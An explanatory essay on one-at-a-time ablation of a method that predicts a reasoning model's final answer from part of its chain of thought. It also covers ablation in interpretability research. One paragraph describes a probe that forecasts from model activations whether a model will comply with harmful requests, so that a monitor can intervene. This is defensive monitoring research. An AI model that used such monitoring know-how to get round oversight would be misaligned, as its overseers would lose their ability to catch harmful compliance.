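# One-at-a-time ablation of a method that predicts a language model's answer from part of its reasoning

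## Predicting a model's answer from part of its reasoning

A reasoning language model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In this text it restates the question, tries a calculation, rechecks it, tries again and at some point settles on an answer. The model draws each word partly at random, so two chains written for the same problem will usually differ and may well end in different answers. A trace (many researchers say "rollout") is one chain of thought sampled on a given problem, together with its final answer. A prefix is the opening part of a trace.

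Researchers have built methods that take a prefix, the first part of a model's reasoning, and estimate how likely the model is to finish with the correct answer. A common way to find out which parts of such a method matter is one-at-a-time ablation, which means removing or replacing a single part, keeping the rest fixed, and recording how much the prediction error changes. Riya Tyagi, Daria Ivanova, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda did this in *Global CoT Analysis* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), exploratory research published in January 2026. Their method groups the steps that recur across many reasoning traces for one problem and uses those groups to make its prediction. They call the procedure "admittedly convoluted", and they tested six changes to it. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what each part does.

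### Why predict an outcome early

The quantity to predict is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer when it continues from a given prefix of its reasoning. The share of correct answers among many sampled continuations estimates this probability. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call it the potential of the prefix and estimate it from 128 continuations. Developers of process reward models, which grade the intermediate steps of a solution, often train them on the same share, as Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*.

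One reason to measure the potential is that human readers are bad at spotting where a trace succeeds or fails. Bachmann and colleagues followed the potential through competition problems and found changes that nobody could have learned about from one finished trace and its answer. In a problem about a woman walking to a coffee shop at different speeds, a small Qwen model set up the equations and solved them for the speed. Most people would call this the hard part, but the potential barely moved. It rose only when the model put the speed back into an equation and worked out the minutes. In other traces, the potential fell when the model followed a sensible-looking approach into a dead end, or stayed near zero until the last line, where the model guessed correctly.

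Early prediction also seems to work to some extent. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and found a signal of eventual correctness within the first few tokens of reasoning, even after controlling for problem difficulty. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that the first reasoning step strongly influences the final answer, especially on harder problems, where models recover less easily from an early mistake.

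*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) applies the same kind of forecast to safety. It trained a linear probe to predict whether a model would refuse a harmful request or comply with it. From the activations after 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict the safety of a response that came up to 50 sentences later, early enough for a monitor to intervene. The probe also beat every method that read only the text, including human annotators and GPT-4.1. This raises some doubt about the method of Tyagi and colleagues, which reads only text, though a mistake in solving a puzzle may well be easier to see in the text than a decision to comply.

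Stopping a trace early could save computation, but it is hard to do well. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), prompting the model to stop and answer worked poorly because its answer had not always settled, even near the end of its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that the chance of a correct final answer is not enough to decide when to stop, because the decision also depends on the chance that the model's current answer is correct. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer, but answering immediately would be right 75% of the time on the first and 25% on the second. The model should stop the first and continue the second, but a perfect forecast of the final outcome would be the same for both. The potential accuracy gain was also small. An oracle that knew the right answers and stopped each trace at its best point gained 1.8 percentage points with a 1.5-billion-parameter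 model and 2.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, though it saved 39% of the tokens.

Tyagi and colleagues instead used prediction to check whether a graph they had compressed from a thousand traces kept anything of substance. If the graph helps predict where a partly written trace will end, it must have kept some real pattern in how the model reasons.

### From a thousand traces to a graph

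The method handles one problem at a time. It starts from 1,000 traces that one model produced on that problem, each labeled by whether its answer was correct. The researchers used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for all but one of the problems. That problem was too hard for gpt-oss-20b, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. The method can't predict anything on a new problem until someone has sampled these traces and labeled them using the right answer.

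A program first cuts every trace into chunks, following a decision tree that the researchers wrote and refined by hand. A chunk is a piece of a trace that expresses one idea, such as a new fact, a single algebraic manipulation, a check of a condition, a restatement of part of the question, or a provisional answer. It is often shorter than a sentence. The researchers chose not to split traces by sentence because a sentence such as "the sum is 12, so 3 divides it, but I still have to check 5" contains several ideas and doesn't fit in any single group.

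The method next looks for chunks that express the same idea in different words, such as "2 divides product: yes" and "So product divisible by 2". A publicly available model (paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2) converts each chunk into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the chunks are, with a maximum of 1.

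The method then groups the chunks by agglomerative clustering. Each chunk starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It measures the similarity of two clusters by their least similar pair of chunks, one from each cluster. Merging stops when no two clusters have a similarity of at least 0.75, so any two chunks in the same final cluster are at least that similar.

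An earlier, less strict version failed because it merged any two chunks that were similar enough. Long chains of slightly different chunks ended up in one huge cluster, with unrelated chunks at either end. Suppose chunks X and Y have a similarity of 0.8, as do Y and Z, but X and Z have a similarity of only 0.5. The old rule puts all three together. The worst-pair rule groups Y with either X or Z and leaves the other out.

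Because the first pass is strict, it leaves some clusters separate even though they mean the same thing. A second pass takes every borderline pair, meaning clusters whose average similarity exceeds 0.75 (the first pass applied this threshold to the worst match), and shows a handful of representative sentences from each cluster to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which judges whether the two belong together. Each pair it judges to belong together gets a link. Merging every linked pair would bring the old chains back, so the Leiden algorithm, a standard tool for finding tightly knit groups in a network, picks out sets of clusters in which at least half of all possible links exist. Five clusters linked in a chain, for example, have only four of the ten possible links, so they stay separate.

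Each final cluster is a group of chunks from many traces that the procedure judged to have the same meaning. Each cluster is a node of the graph, and each trace becomes a walk from node to node. On the six test puzzles, the average trace went from 316 tokens to 33 nodes, and the graphs took up about one thirty-fifth of the space of the original text. Tyagi and colleagues looked through the clusters and found most sensible and a few poor. A related method from Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compresses traces much more. It sorts all reasoning steps into five states and models their order as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Tyagi and colleagues use a far finer graph, and their prediction rule compares whole stretches of a trace.

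### The prediction rule

To make a prediction, the method cuts the prefix into chunks and matches each chunk to an existing cluster, which turns the prefix into a sequence of L nodes. It then finds the traces in the collection that most resemble this prefix and looks at how they ended.

Some resemblances are more informative than others. Nearly every trace restates the question, whatever its answer, so a match on that step is worth little. The method captures this with an entropy weight for each cluster. Let p be the share of correct answers among the traces that pass through cluster v. The binary entropy of the cluster, in bits, is

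H(v) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and its entropy weight is 1 − H(v).

| Correct / incorrect traces through the cluster | Entropy H(v) | Entropy weight 1 − H(v) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weight rises slowly and then steeply as a cluster's outcomes become more one-sided. A 75/25 cluster leans clearly one way but counts only about a third as much as a 90/10 cluster. The formula is symmetric, so a cluster whose traces go wrong 90% of the time has the same weight, 0.53, as one whose traces go right 90% of the time. The weight measures how much a cluster reveals about the outcome, but which outcome it favors enters the prediction only later, through the answers of the matching traces. A cluster that only one trace visits has p equal to 0 or 1, so that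 one trace is enough to give it the full weight of 1.

With the weights in hand, the rule runs as follows for every trace r in the collection.

1. Lay a window of L nodes, as long as the prefix, over the trace, and slide it along one node at a time.
2. At each position, find the longest common subsequence of the prefix and the window. This is the longest list of nodes that occur in both in the same order; other nodes may stand between them.
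3. Add up the entropy weights of the nodes in that subsequence. The sum is the score of the window.
4. Take the best window score as the score of the trace, S(r).

The method then keeps the 20 traces with the highest scores. Write y(r) = 1 if trace r ended in the correct answer and y(r) = 0 if it did not. The predicted share of correct answers is

Σ S(r) y(r) / Σ S(r)

where both sums run over those 20 traces. In words, it is the share of correct answers among the 20 best matches, with each match counting in proportion to its score.

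The sliding window and the gaps allow for variation in how models write out their reasoning. One trace may contain ten chunks about the wording of the question before any computation, while another begins with the computation, so the window slides to find the shared passage wherever it occurs. The gaps preserve the match when one trace includes an extra step, such as a second check of the arithmetic.

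### Five invented traces

In a small invented example of the rule, the prefix has three nodes, A-B-C, with entropy weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Clusters with splits of roughly 68/32, 89/11 and 98.7/1.3 would have these weights. The example compares the prefix with only five traces, which could not produce such splits, so it assumes the clusters come from a larger collection. It keeps the best three traces, while the real method keeps 20.

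| Trace | Answer | Best match with A-B-C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | correct | A, B, C | 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.5 |
| D-A-C-E | wrong | A, C | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |
| D-E-F-C | correct | C | 0.9 |
| D-E-F | wrong | none | 0 |
| F-E-D | wrong | none | 0 |

The first trace matches the prefix in full. The second has four nodes, so a window of three fits in two positions, D-A-C and A-C-E. Both windows contain A followed by C and lose only the 0.5 for B. In the third trace, the first window, D-E-F, shares no node with the prefix, but the second, E-F-C, contains C. The trace gets the score of its better window. The last two traces share no node with the prefix.

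The best three scores are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9, which add up to 3.4. The two correct traces among them contribute 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4. The prediction is 2.4/3.4 = 0.706, or about a 71% chance that a trace beginning with A-B-C will end in the correct answer.

The method looks for the longest common subsequence, which need not be the heaviest, though the five traces don't show this. For example, if the prefix is A-B-C and the window is C-A-B, the longest common subsequence is A-B, with a combined weight of 0.6, although C alone has a weight of 0.9. Under a strict reading of the rule, this window scores 0.6 and C, its most informative match, is ignored.

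### How the researchers tested it

For each problem, Tyagi and colleagues drew about 100 prefixes, each time picking a random trace and then a random length, from one chunk to the entire trace. Predictions therefore range from nearly impossible, when the prefix is only an opening line, to nearly trivial, when the answer is almost explicit in the reasoning.

The prefixes come from the same 1,000 traces that make up the graph. The published rule scores every trace, including the one the prefix came from. Unless the code leaves that trace out, it matches the prefix completely and gets the highest possible score, so it supplies at least a twentieth of the weight in the prediction. The trace's answer is only one more draw from the distribution that the method has to predict, which the researchers measured separately, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense. But the method might do somewhat worse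 on new traces, because they would not have an exact match in the collection.

The ground truth for each prefix is the share of correct answers among 150 fresh continuations by the model. This is the same measurement as the potential of Bachmann and colleagues, with slightly more continuations. It takes some 15,000 continuations per problem, so a forecast that needs no new ones would be attractive. The measured share is itself a little noisy, and even a perfect predictor would show errors about the size of its standard error. With 150 continuations, the standard error is √(0.25/150), or about 0.04, if the true probability is 0.5, and about 0.025 if it is 0.9.

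Tyagi and colleagues first describe the comparison between predicted and measured shares as a correlation, but in their results they report the root mean squared error (RMSE). This is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and measured shares across prefixes, so lower is better. Predictions that were all 20 percentage points too high could still correlate perfectly with the measured shares, but their RMSE would be 0.2. Squaring also gives larger errors more weight, so errors of 0.1 and 0.3 have an average of 0.2 but an RMSE of 0.22.

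The researchers used seven problems. One came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, and they adjusted the method until its predictions on that problem improved. They then tested the method on the other six, which were puzzles they wrote by hand. One puzzle describes a bagel lying flat on a table, has someone slice it in half with a vertical cut, and asks how many holes the two pieces have in total. The correct answer is zero, but the model sometimes answers two. The reported averages cover only the six puzzles, which matters because a method can pick up quirks of the problem it was tuned on.

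On those six, the full method had the lowest average RMSE of the methods Tyagi and colleagues compared, but Gemini 3 Pro, a large general-purpose model from Google, did about as well when given the prefix and 20 of the traces. The researchers also included a baseline that predicts 50% for every prefix, so its error can never exceed 0.5. They concede that none of the methods did very well compared with this baseline.

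## What removing one part at a time measures

The full method's error doesn't show which parts of the method are responsible for it. The entropy weights might account for nearly all of the reduction in error and the sliding window for none, or the reverse. Tyagi and colleagues therefore changed one part at a time and measured the error after each change.

Suppose a method has k parts. Let E be the error of the full method and E₋ᵢ the error of the same method without part i. The effect of part i is

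Δᵢ = E₋ᵢ − E

One-at-a-time ablation compares the full method with k variants, each missing exactly one part, so a method with six parts needs seven runs. The effect of a part is the RMSE of the variant without it minus the RMSE of the full method. If the full method has an RMSE of 0.25 and the variant without part i has an RMSE of 0.28, the effect of part i is 0.03. A positive effect means the part helps, zero means the method does equally well without it, and a negative effect means the method does better without it. The runs take little compute once the researchers have sampled the traces and measured the true shares of correct answers, because they can use the same measurements for every variant.

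The effect measures only how much accuracy the method loses when one part is removed and everything else stays the same, including settings such as the number of matching traces, which the researchers chose with all the parts in place. A variant might do better with 40 matches than with 20, but the effect measures the loss before anyone readjusts these settings.

Removing one part at a time is useful for anyone who wants a simpler method. If the error hardly changes without the hand-written decision tree for chunks, for example, nobody else needs to write one. But the change in error doesn't measure how much of the total accuracy a part accounts for. A car won't start if either its battery or its fuel pump is removed. Each removal reduces the car's speed to zero, but the two parts can't each account for all of that speed.

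### Why the effects need not add up

The effects of removing each part separately don't necessarily add up to the full method's gain over a baseline. Suppose a method with two parts has an error of 0.20, and the baseline, which is the same method without either part, has an error of 0.40. The gain is 0.20, but the two effects can add up to 0, 0.20, or 0.40.

| How the two parts relate | Error without part 1 | Error without part 2 | Sum of the two effects |
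|---|---|---|---|
| Each helps by itself | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 |
| Both do the same job | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Neither works without the other | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 |

When both parts do the same job, removing either one has no effect because the other still does it. A reader who dropped both parts because of those results would double the error. When neither part works without the other, as with a car's battery and fuel pump, removing either one loses the whole gain, so adding the two effects counts the gain twice. The sum is guaranteed to match the gain only if each part lowers the error by the same amount whether or not the other is there, and single removals can't show whether that holds.

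The sum of the six effects can also differ from the method's gain over the baseline because the baseline lacks parts that every variant keeps. Tyagi and colleagues' baseline is a constant guess of 50%, which uses no traces, graph or matching. All six variants still match the prefix against the thousand traces through a graph, so none of the six effects includes what the matching itself contributes.

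### Where the design comes from

In medicine, ablation is the surgical removal of tissue. Physiologists used it to study the brain by destroying one region in an animal and observing which abilities the animal lost. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word into the field in a tutorial on speech understanding systems, which he gave in 1974 and published in 1975. Engineers had designed every component of these systems but couldn't tell how much each one contributed to overall performance. Removing components was a way to find out. This works only if the system still runs without the component, so researchers often have to replace it with something simpler.

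Psychologists use the same design to study treatments and call it a dismantling study or a component analysis. Dallery, Cassidy and Raiff (2013), in *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions*, give the example of a phone program that helps people stop smoking, which might combine self-monitoring with a counselor on call. Counselors cost money, so it matters whether the program works as well without them. In a dropout analysis, researchers start with the full program and withdraw components, as in an ablation. In an add-in analysis, they test components alone or in combination before testing the full program.

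Dropout analysis can mislead when it is used on people. If one component of a treatment teaches a skill, the patient keeps the skill after researchers withdraw the component, so the component looks useless. A prediction method doesn't have this problem because it keeps nothing from its previous run, so researchers can remove its parts in any order.

Removing a part tests whether it is necessary for the full method's accuracy, while adding it to a bare baseline tests whether it is sufficient for some improvement without the others. Ward-Horner and Sturmey (2010), in *Component analyses using single-subject experimental designs*, reviewed 30 articles and found that most had identified a necessary component, but most of these had not tested whether it was sufficient. Similarly, the ablation by Tyagi and colleagues can show that the prediction gets worse without the sliding window, but not that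 a sliding window would improve a method that had none of the other parts.

Researchers sometimes add the parts to a baseline one after another and credit each with the improvement it brings. These credits always add up to the total gain, because each step starts where the last one ended, but they depend on the order. In the invented method whose two parts do the same job, whichever part is added first gets the full 0.20 and the other gets nothing. If neither part works without the other, the part added second gets all the credit. Dallery and colleagues advise researchers to check first whether the parts' effects are independent, because the effects are additive only if they are.

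Some components do harm. The meta-analysis *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* used 55 studies with 3,275 patients to estimate how each component of the therapy changed the odds that a patient would respond. Muscle relaxation appeared to lower those odds. The studies tested different packages of components, so this was a statistical comparison across packages, not an experiment that removed relaxation from one of them. It is still a good reason to take negative effects seriously when they appear in an ablation.

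### Rival methods and different settings

Comparing a method with a rival measures how well the whole method performs, but not how much any one part contributes. The full method nearly tied with Gemini 3 Pro, which was given 20 of the traces to read. Because the two have no parts in common, that result can't be used to judge the sliding windows or the entropy weights.

The researchers also ran Gemini without the 20 traces, and its average error was higher than that of a constant 50% guess. The two versions in a one-at-a-time ablation should differ in only one respect, but these prompts differed in more than the traces. The prompt with the traces also told Gemini which answer was correct and which was the common error, while the prompt without them only listed the possible answers. Some of the difference in error could come from that extra information.

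Changing a setting is a different kind of experiment from removing a part. If the researchers had averaged over the best 50 traces instead of the best 20, they would have kept every part of the method and measured how sensitive it is to that number. Fostiropoulos and Itti (2023) count the two kinds of change separately in *ABLATOR*, which presents software for running large-scale ablations. They tested the software on a model for tabular data, studying 6 components of the model's architecture, 8 model settings, 3 training settings and 4 ways to prepare the data. For this, they trained 2,337 models on 11 datasets.

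Removing a part sometimes also means changing a setting. One variant that Tyagi and colleagues tested averages over all 1,000 traces. This removes the step that selects the best matches, but it also sets the number of traces averaged to its maximum. The result can't show whether averaging over 20 traces is better than averaging over 10 or 50.

### The six variants

Tyagi and colleagues gave each variant a short name. Each differs from the full method in the one respect listed here.

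| Variant | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| use_all_rollouts | The weighted average covers all 1,000 traces, not the best 20 | Selecting the best matches |
| strict_subsequence | The matching nodes must be contiguous | Allowing gaps in a match |
| use_sentences | Sentences replace chunks, both in the graph and in the prefix | The hand-written chunking procedure |
| no_sliding | Only the first L nodes of each trace count | Looking for the match anywhere in a trace |
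| ignore_entropy | Every matching node adds 1 to the score | Giving informative clusters more weight |
| unweighted | The prediction is the plain share of correct answers among the best 20 | Giving better matches more say |

Allowing gaps can make a large difference to a score. Suppose the prefix has ten nodes and a trace contains the same ten in the same order, with one extra check after the fifth. A ten-node window of the trace then covers nine of the prefix's nodes, and the full method counts all nine. Under strict_subsequence, only the five nodes before the extra check count, because the check breaks the match.

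Entropy weights can reverse the ranking of two traces. Suppose one trace shares four restatements of the question with the prefix, each with a weight of 0.03, and another shares a single decisive calculation with a weight of 0.92. The full method scores them 0.12 and 0.92. With ignore_entropy, the scores are 4 and 1, so the uninformative match ranks higher. The unweighted variant still uses entropy weights to pick the same 20 traces as the full method, and changes only how much each counts in the final average.

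Of the six changes, use_sentences changes an earlier step than the others. It replaces chunks with sentences, so the researchers have to build a new graph with different clusters and therefore different entropy weights. The other five keep the same graph and change how the method gets a prediction from it. No variant removes the clusters, the embedding model or the second pass with GPT-4o-mini.

### Single removals in the five traces

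The small example with five traces shows how these changes affect actual scores. Its prefix was A-B-C, with entropy weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the full method predicted a 0.706 chance of a correct answer. If the true share is 0.75, the full method has an RMSE of 0.044, because with only one prefix the RMSE is the distance between the prediction and the true share.

| Method | Scores of the first three traces | Prediction | Error | Effect |
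|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 | 2.4/3.4 = 0.706 | 0.044 | |
| no_sliding | 1.5, 1.0, 0 | 1.5/2.5 = 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.106 |
| ignore_entropy | 3, 2, 1 | 4/6 = 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| unweighted | 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| use_all_rollouts | 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 | 2.4/3.4 = 0.706 | 0.044 | 0 |

Without the sliding window, the method uses only the first three nodes of each trace. The third trace, D-E-F-C, has C in fourth place, so it loses its whole score and its correct answer no longer counts toward the prediction. The second trace, D-A-C-E, keeps its score because A and C are among its first three nodes. This trace ended in a wrong answer, and it now has more influence on the prediction.

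The ignore_entropy and unweighted variants make the same prediction for different reasons. With ignore_entropy, the scores become counts of matching nodes, and the two correct traces have 3 and 1 of the 6 points. The unweighted variant ignores the scores after choosing its three traces, two of which are correct. The use_all_rollouts variant changes nothing here because the two remaining traces score zero and add no weight. Among a thousand real traces, many of the extra ones would have nonzero scores.

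With strict_subsequence, whether allowing gaps helps or hurts depends on how the program breaks ties, which the published description doesn't specify. In the second trace A and C are adjacent, but in the prefix B comes between them. If the match must be contiguous in both, as the alternative name "strict_substring" suggests, it can contain either A or C but not both, and the two options are equally long. If the program picks C, the trace scores 0.9, the prediction is 2.4/3.3 = 0.727, and the error falls to 0.023, so the method does better without gaps. If it picks A, the trace scores 0.1, the prediction is 2.4/2.5 = 0.96, and the error rises to 0.21, so the method does worse without them.

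The example also shows why a removal's effect is informative only if it holds over many prefixes. If the true share were 0.65 and the predictions stayed the same, the error would be 0.056 for the full method, 0.050 for no_sliding, and 0.017 for both ignore_entropy and unweighted. All three removals would then look like improvements.

### What the study found

All six variants had a higher average RMSE than the full method. Tyagi and colleagues describe use_all_rollouts, strict_subsequence and use_sentences as only slightly worse and the other three as significantly worse. They conclude that the sliding window, the entropy weights and the weighted average are essential, and that selecting the best 20 traces, allowing gaps and splitting the text into chunks are secondary.

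They plotted each variant's error on each problem as a point. The text gives no values, not even averages, and names no statistical test behind the word "significantly". Readers can therefore see the order of the variants and their division into two groups, but have no exact effects to compare with the full method's own error.

The result for sentences is probably the most useful in practice. Software routinely splits text into sentences, so someone applying the method to a new problem could reasonably start with them.

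Two of the other results are harder to reconcile. Averaging over all 1,000 traces includes 980 that the full method discards, yet it did little harm. If the best 20 traces had an average score of 5 and the rest an average score of 1, the rest would hold about 91% of the weight, and the prediction would move toward the overall share of correct answers. Most traces may score much lower than 1, or the overall share may be a decent guess for many prefixes, especially short ones that contain little besides the question.

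Giving the top 20 traces equal weight, however, made the predictions considerably worse, even though all 20 had already passed the selection. The source trace, which the prefix was taken from, may explain this. It gets the highest score unless the code excludes it. If its score is twice that of each of the other 19, it gets 2/21 of the weight, or 9.5%, compared with 5% under equal weighting. Late in a trace the answer is often nearly settled, so the source trace's answer is a very good predictor of the answers that new continuations will reach. Some of the weighted average's benefit could therefore come from the extra weight on the source trace. Rerunning both versions without that trace would test this.

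Tyagi and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in the main text than in the appendix. In the main text, they call the procedure "locally optimal" and write that any "attempt to simplify it leads to a drop in prediction accuracy." In the appendix, which contains the study itself, they warn that the three small differences "may reflect prompt-to-prompt variance rather than a robust effect". Both statements fit the averages, because all six variants did worse on average, but for three of them the gap is so small that testing on six other puzzles might have reversed it.

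The appendix is a better guide than the main text's claim about "any attempt" to simplify the method. The claim covers six attempts, and the researchers doubt that the drop is real for half of them. It is also inconsistent with another passage in the main text, which says that the method performs about equally well with sentences and with chunks. A reader who saw only the claim would keep the chunking procedure for accuracy, although the study gives little reason to think that accuracy depends on it.

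## What takes the place of a removed part

When Tyagi and colleagues removed the chunking procedure, they still had to divide the traces somehow, so they used sentences. Their result compares chunks with sentences, and it can't show how the method would do with paragraphs or twenty-word pieces. Most parts of most methods are like this, because the later steps need some input. Anyone who removes a part has to put something else in its place, and the ablation measures the part's effect relative to that replacement.

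A few parts can be switched off. *YouRA* (2026) presents an AI agent for autonomous research and disables four of its components one at a time: the layer of outside tools, the procedure for redesigning work after reflection, the persistent record of the project's state, and a separate high-level controller. Each removal caused a statistically significant drop in the average score across 30 combinations of model and task. But the underlying language model still runs without the tools or the record, so what it can do unaided takes their place. A stronger model might do more unaided, which would make the same component look less useful.

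All six variants of the prediction method have a replacement in them, and for each one the researchers could have chosen differently.

| Part removed | What the variant uses instead | Another possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Best window | The first window | The whole trace as one window |
| Entropy weights | A weight of 1 for every cluster | More weight for rarer clusters |
| Score weights in the final average | Equal weights | Weights that depend only on rank |
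| Best 20 traces | All 1,000 traces | 20 traces drawn at random |
| Gaps in a match | No gaps | Gaps of one node at most |
| Chunks | Sentences | Paragraphs |

In the example with five invented traces, the prefix was A-B-C and the true share of correct answers was 0.75. Replacing the best window with the first one raised the error by 0.106. Other replacements change the error by different amounts.

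| What replaces the best window | Scores of the first three traces | Prediction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first window | 1.5, 1.0, 0 | 0.600 | 0.106 |
| The average over all windows | 1.5, 1.0, 0.45 | 0.661 | 0.045 |
| The whole trace as one window | 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.706 | 0 |

The first row tests whether the method should look beyond the opening of a trace. The last row would test whether it needs a window at all, since a match anywhere in the trace would still count, but none of the six variants does this. Tyagi and colleagues call the sliding window essential, but they have evidence only that the method should look beyond the opening. A window could still be needed, because without one, a match in a long trace could collect nodes from unrelated passages.

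*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, calls swapping a component for a simpler counterpart the most rigorous design, provided a natural counterpart exists. Sentences are a natural counterpart to chunks. The sliding window has at least two natural counterparts, so "we removed the sliding window" is an incomplete description of the experiment unless the replacement is also named.

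### Replacements inside a neural network

Researchers who study the insides of language models ran into this problem early. These models are stacks of layers, and each layer contains components such as attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. Each component outputs a vector. To find out whether a component matters for a task, researchers change its output while the model runs and see how much worse the model does. They can't leave the output blank, because later layers do arithmetic on it.

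Write A(x) for the output of component A on input x, and M_A(x, a) for the model's prediction on x when someone sets that output to a. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which gives M_A(x, 0).
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over many inputs, M_A(x, E[A(X)]).
- Resample ablation sets it to the component's output on another input X′, drawn at random, M_A(x, A(X′)).

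All three replacements erase what the component had computed about x, and can also do damage unrelated to the component's job. A vector of zeros may be far from anything the component outputs, so the later layers receive an input unlike any they had in training. An average of very different outputs may be just as far from any real one. Resampling avoids this by using the component's real output on another input, but that output carries false information about x. If the component encodes which name came first in a sentence, the later layers receive a name from some other sentence.

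Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), call the loss of information about x "deletion" and the additional damage "spoofing". Only deletion reflects what the component contributes. To keep spoofing as small as they can, they replace the output with whichever constant does the least harm:

Δ_opt = min_a E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))] − E[L(M(X), M(X))]

Here L is a loss that measures how far a prediction is from the full model's prediction. The first term is the loss under the best constant replacement. The second is the full model's own loss, which is zero for the usual choices of L because the model is compared with itself. Researchers who compare predictions with the correct answers instead have to subtract the full model's ordinary error.

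In an invented example, a component outputs 1 for half of all inputs and 7 for the other half. The rest of the model squares that number, so the model outputs 1 or 49. The loss is the squared difference from the full model's output.

| Replacement | Value passed on | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1,201 |
| Resample | 1 or 7 at random | 1,152 |
| Mean | 4 | 657 |
| Optimal | 5 | 576 |

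None of these four replacements depends on the input, so they all delete the same information. The missing information about which kind of input came in accounts for a loss of 576. Zero ablation more than doubles that loss, and the excess comes entirely from the choice of zero.

The best constant can never give a higher average loss than zero, the mean or a resampled value. Zero and the mean are themselves constants. Resampling picks a constant at random, and the average loss over those picks can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Nobody can solve directly for the best constant in a real model, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent.

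They compared the methods on GPT-2-small, an old and much-studied language model, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". Their standard of comparison was counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on a copy of the prompt that uses other, random names. The copy keeps the sentence structure, so the replacement fits its surroundings. But someone has to invent a suitable copy for every task, and for some tasks there may be none.

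| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation gave an effect nine times as large as optimal ablation did. On Li and Janson's account, about 89% of the effect zero ablation measured was therefore spoofing. The evidence for optimal ablation is that its ranking of the components correlated most closely with the hand-built yardstick's, although it needs nothing built by hand. Its smaller effects are not evidence in its favor, because its definition guarantees them.

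The choice of replacement can also change how good a whole explanation looks. Other researchers had identified by hand a circuit for this task, a small set of connections that they believed performs it. Researchers evaluate a circuit by ablating everything outside it. With optimal ablation, Li and Janson's search algorithm found, at best, a circuit of the same size with a loss 29% lower than the handmade one's. With the other replacements, the algorithm found smaller circuits with losses 84% to 85% lower than the handmade one's. The handmade circuit therefore looks fairly good with optimal ablation but very poor with the other replacements.

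Later work has looked more at zero and mean ablation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, describes optimal ablation as a novel approach and warns that zeros can introduce disruptions that never occur naturally in the model. Li and Subramani's results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) give less reason for concern. They removed whole circuits from five models on six tasks, using zeros and then means, and compared the drops in accuracy. The correlation between the two methods was 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. For circuits made of single neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they had found the circuits. They list optimal ablation as an alternative but did not test it. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), which also used GPT-2-small, the same MLP block ranked first under both zero and mean ablation, but the size of the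 effects depended on the replacement.

These results are more consistent with Li and Janson's than they seem. Removing a whole circuit often does so much damage that the choice of replacement hardly matters, and accuracy can't fall below zero. Ranking single components by a continuous loss depends on smaller differences, so the replacement can more easily change the order. It would be reasonable to trust a large effect under any of these methods, but not the exact size of an effect.

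Li and Subramani also tested whether the damage from removing a circuit was specific to its task. They compared removing each circuit with removing a random set of components of the same size and mix, and counted only the extra loss of accuracy. They then removed the circuits of other tasks. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that they found with one of their two methods were important but not specific to any one task, because removing another task's circuit hurt a task nearly as much as removing its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points.

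### The best constant for the entropy weights

The ignore_entropy variant gives every cluster a weight of 1. Any other positive constant would give the same predictions, so the choice of 1 is harmless, unlike the choice of zero in the invented network. If every cluster had a weight of 0.3, for example, all scores would shrink by the same factor. The same 20 traces would still score highest, and the factor would cancel in the final average. (A constant of zero would give every trace a score of zero, and the prediction would be 0/0.) Equal weights therefore amount to both mean ablation and optimal ablation. The same is true of the equal weights in the unweighted variant, but not necessarily of the first window in no_sliding.

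Shuffling the entropy weights among the clusters would be the counterpart of resample ablation. It would keep some weights high and others low but break their connection to outcomes. Shuffled weights would probably do worse than equal ones because they would favor the wrong clusters, so comparing the real weights only with shuffled ones would exaggerate the value of the real weights.

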